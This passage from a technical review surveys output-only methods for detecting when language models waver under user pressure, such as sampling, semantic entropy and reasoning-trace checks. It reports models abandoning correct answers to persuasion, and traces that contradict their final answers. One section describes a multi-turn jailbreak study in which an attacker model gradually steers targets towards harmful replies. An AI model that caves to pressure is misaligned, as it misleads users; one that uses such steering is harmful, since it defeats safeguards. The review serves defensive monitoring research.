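*c* = exp( (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(token, given all earlier text) )

In one study, Llama-3.1-8B answered factual questions and then received a persuasive follow-up. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, called the calibration error, grew by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions because the model became overconfident. In an average of 23.7 per cent of the conversations where its confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. High confidence after a challenge is therefore poor evidence that the challenge had no effect. Copying may explain part of the rise in confidence, because the words of an answer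 become easier to predict once they have appeared in the conversation.

Tran compared this likelihood with three other measures on the same conversations: the confidence the model stated when asked, a probe fitted to activations from the first turn, and P(True), which is the probability of "true" when the model is asked whether its own answer is true or false. The table shows the chance that each measure ranks a right answer above a wrong one, for 195 trivia questions put to Qwen2.5-7B.

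| Measure | First answer | After the user argues for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Activation probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The probe lost about as much accuracy as the likelihood did, so access to activations would not have helped an observer who relied on this probe. P(True) was also the best at distinguishing pressure from a harmless extra turn. It changed by less than 0.01 on average when the user only asked the model to answer again, and fell by 0.26 when the user argued for a wrong answer. The harmless request raised the likelihood by 0.14 and lowered stated confidence by 0.10, so the extra turn itself affects both. Stated confidence fell only in Qwen2.5-7B. In Phi-4, another open model, it rose after all four kinds of follow-up.

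The evidence for P(True) is less consistent across studies. On the same model and trivia benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that P(True)'s calibration error rose from 31 to 38 points after persuasion, while Tran found a small fall, from 22 to 20. The studies used different persuasive messages. An observer without token probabilities could estimate P(True) by asking the true-or-false question several times and counting how often the model answers "true". Each question should go into a separate copy of the conversation, because repeating it in the same one would challenge the model again.

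### Repeated samples

Repeated sampling requires only text. The observer sends the same conversation about ten times at a temperature above zero and counts the different answers. The chances for the two-answer example at temperature 1 are as follows.

| A's lead | Probability of A | B appears at least once in ten samples | B appears at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 17 per cent | 1 per cent |
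| 1 | 0.731 | 96 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.05 per cent | almost never |
| 5 | 0.993 | 6 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

Flagging a conversation at the first B in ten samples would usually catch the fall from 4 to 1, but it would also flag a sixth of calm conversations. Requiring two Bs nearly eliminates these false alarms and still catches four in five such falls. The fall from 10 to 5 is larger, but ten samples would usually miss it. At a lead of 5, an observer would need about 450 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one B. Sampling therefore detects when a model is close to changing its answer, but may miss a large internal change in a model that is not.

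Counting works for letters or numbers, but two sentences can give the same answer in different words. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) gives the procedure:

1. Draw *k* replies to the same prompt.
2. Ask a separate language-inference model whether each reply implies each of the others.
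3. Group two replies together if the model gives implication a probability above 0.5 in both directions.
4. Calculate *H* = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c, where *p*_c is the share of replies in group *c*.
5. Divide by ln *k* to get a value between 0 and 1.

If all ten replies have the same meaning, the score is 0. A nine-to-one split scores 0.14, and a seven-to-three split scores 0.27. Ten replies make 45 pairs, so the second model may need to make up to 90 judgments, two per pair, to group them.

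Later methods mostly refine the comparison of sampled replies. Kernel language entropy uses the same samples and the same inference model but measures degrees of similarity instead of sorting replies into groups. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) places it at the same level of computation as semantic entropy, with ten samples for each. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines the groups with the token probabilities of every sampled reply, because each can catch errors that the other misses. This requires a service that returns token probabilities.

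In the broadest recent comparison, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 output-only methods on four models and four question-answering settings. No method was best throughout, but methods that compare candidate answers or combine several signals generally did well. Methods that used a known set of possible answers had a clearer advantage when one was available, which favours simple counting for multiple-choice questions. Wang and Zhang did not test the methods in arguments with a user. *Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) notes that researchers have mainly applied semantic measures to question answering, summaries and translation.

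A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of zero. *From Tokens to Semantics* acknowledges that consistently confident errors remain hard to identify, and pressure makes this problem worse. After the models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* changed their answers, they were about as confident in the new answers as they had been in the old ones. Entropy could then rise only briefly around the change, or not at all if the change happened within one turn.

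The observer can reduce this problem by grouping calm and pressured replies together. If ten calm replies are all A and ten pressured replies are all B, each set has zero entropy, but the combined set has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Subtracting the average entropy of the two sets from the combined entropy measures how far the answers moved. For ten calm As against seven pressured As and three Bs, the result is 0.12. Small values can arise by chance, so the observer should first compare two sets of calm replies.

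### Reworded questions

Some services do not let developers set the temperature. An observer can still create variation by rewording the original question several times, then replay the conversation with each version and compare the answers. If the answer stays the same across rewordings in a calm conversation but changes under pressure, its lead over other answers has probably shrunk. Wang and Zhang rate the cost of such methods as medium, the same as for semantic entropy.

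*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) proposes a stricter version for closed models. The observer deletes or replaces a word that seems to drive the answer, then, as a control, makes an edit of similar length in a similar position. If the first edit changes the answer more, this suggests that the answer depends on that word. In the opening case, the observer could replace "sure" in one version of the challenge and a less important word in another. This method needs extra queries and gives a coarser signal than the paper's main method, which uses token probabilities. Its performance on closed frontier models is unknown.

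The observer should vary either the question or the challenge, but not both at once. The wording of a challenge matters little when it names another answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models abandoned 66.5 per cent of right answers when a wrong answer appeared in identical lines and 65.9 per cent when each line worded it differently. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* reports that wording does matter when the challenge names no other answer. With a challenge such as "Are you sure?", it is therefore safer to keep the challenge fixed and reword the question. The observer should also ask each version in a calm conversation, because some wordings may be harder for the model even without pressure.

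### The trace against the answer

If the provider returns the raw reasoning, an observer can repeat Li and colleagues' check by having a judge model identify the answer in the reasoning and comparing it with the answer in the reply. In their tests, mismatches occurred from the first challenge through the eighth, so an observer doesn't need to wait for pressure to build up before checking.

The trace is a good detector of disagreement with the reply but a poor detector of wrong answers, although Li and colleagues call it a reliable detector of trouble. In about half of Qwen3-32B's first wrong answers on the two multiple-choice sets, the trace was no longer right either, and it may have agreed with the reply on the same wrong option. When the researchers rewrote replies that disagreed with their traces, 56 per cent of the rewrites on general-knowledge questions turned a right answer into a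 wrong one, so at least that share of the flagged replies had been right.

A reasoning trace without a clear conclusion may also be a useful sign of strain. GPT-4o, the second judge, found a clear conclusion in every trace it checked where the reasoning and the answer were both right, but not in every trace followed by a wrong answer. A provider's summary of the reasoning could hide this sign.

### The path of the conversation

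Steering a model towards a refused request usually takes the conversation through several subjects, and an outside program can track these changes. The program uses a text encoder to turn each message into a vector, and similar messages tend to have vectors that are close together. The successive vectors form a path. Kulkarni measured similar paths in the target model's activations, but this method needs only the text.

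Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested whether the shape of the path predicts whether an attack succeeds. They used Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, which began with harmless messages and built each new one on the last reply. The targets were GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen-2.5-7B and a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. If a target refused, the attacker could withdraw its message and try another wording, up to twice. An attack succeeded if, within eight turns, a judge model scored a reply above 0.8 out of 1 for meeting the harmful aim. Of 7,525 attacks, 69.6 per cent succeeded.

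The researchers used two encoders, one based on word frequencies and the other a neural network. For each path, they calculated the total length, the straight-line distance between its ends, the average step and similar quantities. They also measured patterns over time, such as the longest unbroken decline in a single dimension. They then trained two kinds of classifier on these measurements to predict whether an attack had succeeded.

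The first score was nearly perfect, at 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing. But every failed attack lasted eight turns, while successful ones averaged 3.3, so a classifier could do well just by counting turns. Removing the number of turns from the inputs left the score at 0.991, because path length, which also grows with every message, became the main predictor.

To remove this advantage, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to its first six. This left 2,926 conversations, of which 21.9 per cent were successful attacks. The scores fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, and the choice of encoder made little difference. The best classifier flagged 68 per cent of the successful attacks, but only 32 per cent of the conversations it flagged were successful attacks. At those rates, it would also have flagged about 40 per cent of the failed attacks.

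They estimated how much of the original result came from length with a standard formula, score = Φ(*d*/√2). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *d* is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. A score of 0.991 gives *d* = 3.35, and a score of 0.70 gives *d* = 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add up, so the share due to length is

(3.35² − 0.74²) / 3.35² ≈ 0.95

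The figure of 95 per cent is approximate, because the formula assumes normal distributions and the two scores come from different sets of conversations.

The smaller signal appeared early. The researchers removed turns from the end of the six-turn conversations and compared their classifier with Llama Guard 4.

| Turns available | Path classifier | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
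| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The comparison favours the path classifier because it was trained to predict success using other attacks of the same kind. Llama Guard classifies text as harmful or harmless, and the early turns of both successful and failed attacks are meant to look harmless.

Some of the remaining signal may be unrelated to shape. Success rates ranged from 48 per cent against GPT-OSS-120B to 81 per cent against Qwen-2.5-7B, so a classifier could score better by recognising the target's writing style. Cutting the conversations to six turns also changed the sample, because all the failures were long enough to keep but only about 640 of roughly 5,240 successes were. The successes behind the lower scores were therefore unusually slow, and the signal for quick ones could be stronger or weaker.

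Ozmen and Majumdar list other limits, including their use of a single attack method and a single judge. The most serious gap for detecting attacks is that the data contain no harmless conversations. The study shows that the path gives some indication of which attacks will succeed, but it could not test whether the path distinguishes an attack from an ordinary conversation that changes subject. Kulkarni describes a related system, DeepContext, which also tracks a conversation with an outside encoder and reached an F1 score of 0.84 at detecting attacks.

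None of these scores measures strain in the target model. The encoder computes the vectors from the text, so two models that produced the same text would have the same path even if their activations differed. Half of the messages come from the attacker, and the path mostly follows the subjects the attacker chooses and what the replies allow the attacker to try next. In the opening case, eight identical challenges and nine identical answers would move the path back and forth between two points after the original question, so its length would depend on the number of turns and not on the model's internal state.

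### An open model as a stand-in

An observer can also give the conversation to an open model and read that model's probabilities or activations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a small open model calculates how improbable the closed model's text is. This takes one pass through the small model and no further calls to the closed one. High improbability may mean that the closed model was uncertain, or that the small model has less information about the subject.

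The best evidence for reading activations this way is *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026). In the study, open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters read a source document, a question and another model's answer. A classifier then used the reader's activations and attention, along with some measures of the text, to decide whether the source supported the answer. On a test set with answers from six models, the best classifier for each reader scored between 0.81 and 0.84, and the two best readers reached 0.85 on GPT-4's answers. Scores fell to between 0.73 and 0.77 on a collection kept out of training. Balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, was 67 to 70 per cent on that collection, compared with 75 per cent for an existing fact-checking model.

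The reader's size hardly mattered, and about half of the classifier's weight was on the reader's attention to the source. This suggests that the method detects a mismatch between two texts, which any competent reader could notice. It does not need to recover anything about the state of the model that wrote the answer, and Singh and colleagues do not claim that it does. In an argument over "Are you sure?", there is usually no source document to compare with the reply.

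A stand-in can be trained to resemble the target more closely. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains one on 1,000 replies from the target, ten for each of 100 prompts, and uses it to estimate the target's uncertainty. But two networks can give similar replies and still have different activations, so matching outputs does not ensure that strain in one corresponds to strain in the other. It is discouraging that Kulkarni's classifiers transferred poorly between models even though all the models had processed the same conversations.

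*Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) uses a stand-in model for a narrower task. The stand-in, Qwen3-32B, selects the steps in another model's reasoning trace that matter most for the answer. The original model then outputs a confidence estimate based on the shortened trace. Reported gains in error detection include 5.9 and 8.0 per cent. Both target models were open models that the researchers treated as closed, and one belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the stand-in, so the gain may be smaller for an unrelated commercial model.

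*Mycelium* (2026) notes that methods using internal signals often depend on a particular architecture, layer or version of a model. Methods that use only outputs work across models, but they need extra model calls and measure reliability indirectly. Reading the activations of an open model as a stand-in avoids some of those calls, but still depends on a particular model. Researchers could test this approach by running the same conversations through pairs of open models and checking whether the conversations that most displace one model's activations also most displace the other's.

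### Time per token

Delays in a model's replies might indicate strain, as hesitation can in a person. Abreu Filho (2026), in *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence*, proposes a measure of this kind for refusals, based on the idea that a robust refusal requires extra computation when a request turns harmful, while the model's next-token probabilities stay concentrated on a few tokens. Time per token is one suggested measure of this "friction". The paper sets out a protocol but reports no experiments.

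The design of most language models makes the signal unlikely. A standard model of fixed depth passes every token through the same layers and performs the same number of multiplications, whatever the text is about. A large displacement in the activations changes only the values being multiplied. A model with 32 billion parameters performs about 64 billion arithmetic operations per token. Attention adds more as the conversation grows, but it adds just as many in a calm conversation of the same length.

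Abreu Filho acknowledges that computation per token is typically constant in these models and that timings depend on hardware, caching and how a service groups requests. Some systems run faster on predictable text because a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. A stock refusal could therefore arrive faster than an unusual explanation. The difference would reflect how well the small model predicted the text, so timing is at best a rough substitute for token probabilities.

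Total reply time is more likely to change, because a challenged model may write a longer reasoning trace. If the service reports the number of tokens, that is a better measure of the trace's length than time. However, a longer trace may mean that the model is sensibly reconsidering the question rather than showing strain. The paper's other suggested measures, such as the size of activations, require access to the model.

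### How to validate a detector

A proper test needs a model whose activations researchers can read and a detector that cannot use them. It could run as follows:

1. Choose open-weight models from several families and set at least one family aside.
2. Select questions that each model answers correctly, and record the lead of the right answer.
3. For each question, write a pressured and a calm conversation with the same topic, number of turns and approximate length. Mention the same wrong answers in both.
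4. Replay the same first answer in both conversations, and measure strain at layers and positions chosen beforehand.
5. Build the detector from outputs alone, and fix its alarm threshold on the first group of models.
6. Test it once, without adjustments, on new questions and on the models set aside.

Researchers could measure strain as displacement beyond what a harmless rewording causes, as in Zhao and colleagues' work on images and captions, but they should choose the measure before they see the results. Tran's study shows why. Neither of its two registered predictions held. One was that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 0.17. A later finding about the activation probe appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but in three models, 29 to 59 per cent of probes trained on shuffled labels produced an effect at least as large as the one from the real labels.

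Even a calm follow-up can change a model's answers, so the calm conversations need their own control. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models abandoned 10.3 per cent of right answers when asked to double-check and 19.7 per cent after six reminders such as "Please review the question carefully". These messages invited reconsideration without suggesting an answer. A remark that requests nothing, like the one in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, is a better control for an extra turn. A third group of conversations with no follow-up would show the effect of the remark itself.

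A detector could succeed in this design merely by recognising the user's complaints. It should therefore take only the model's replies as input, and it should outperform simple baselines that use the number of turns, the length of the replies or the user's messages. Because the replies may still echo the complaints, a better test is whether the detector's score rises with measured strain among conversations that contain exactly the same complaints and still end in the right answer.

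The steering test suggested earlier for a model's self-reports would also work for this detector. If the detector responded when researchers added the pressure direction during a calm conversation, but not when they added a control direction, the user's words could not explain the result. If it responded only to real challenges, it would probably be detecting pressure from the user rather than strain in the model.

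The number of conversations depends on the smallest effect the test should find. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are wrong in calm conversations and 10 per cent under pressure. For a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the usual formula for two independent groups gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

conversations in each group. Pairing could reduce this. If pressure only added errors and every question that went wrong in the calm version also went wrong under pressure, about 155 pairs would be enough. Researchers cannot count on that in advance, and a smaller effect needs far more data. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent would take nearly 1,500 conversations per group.

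These figures apply to one model and to a difference in errors, not to the detector's accuracy. With 430 calm conversations, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. At nine replies per conversation, the two groups of 430 would require 7,740 replies, or 77,400 if the detector needed ten samples of each reply. More conversations with one model cannot show whether the detector works on another, so once the study reaches this size, researchers would learn more by adding a model family.
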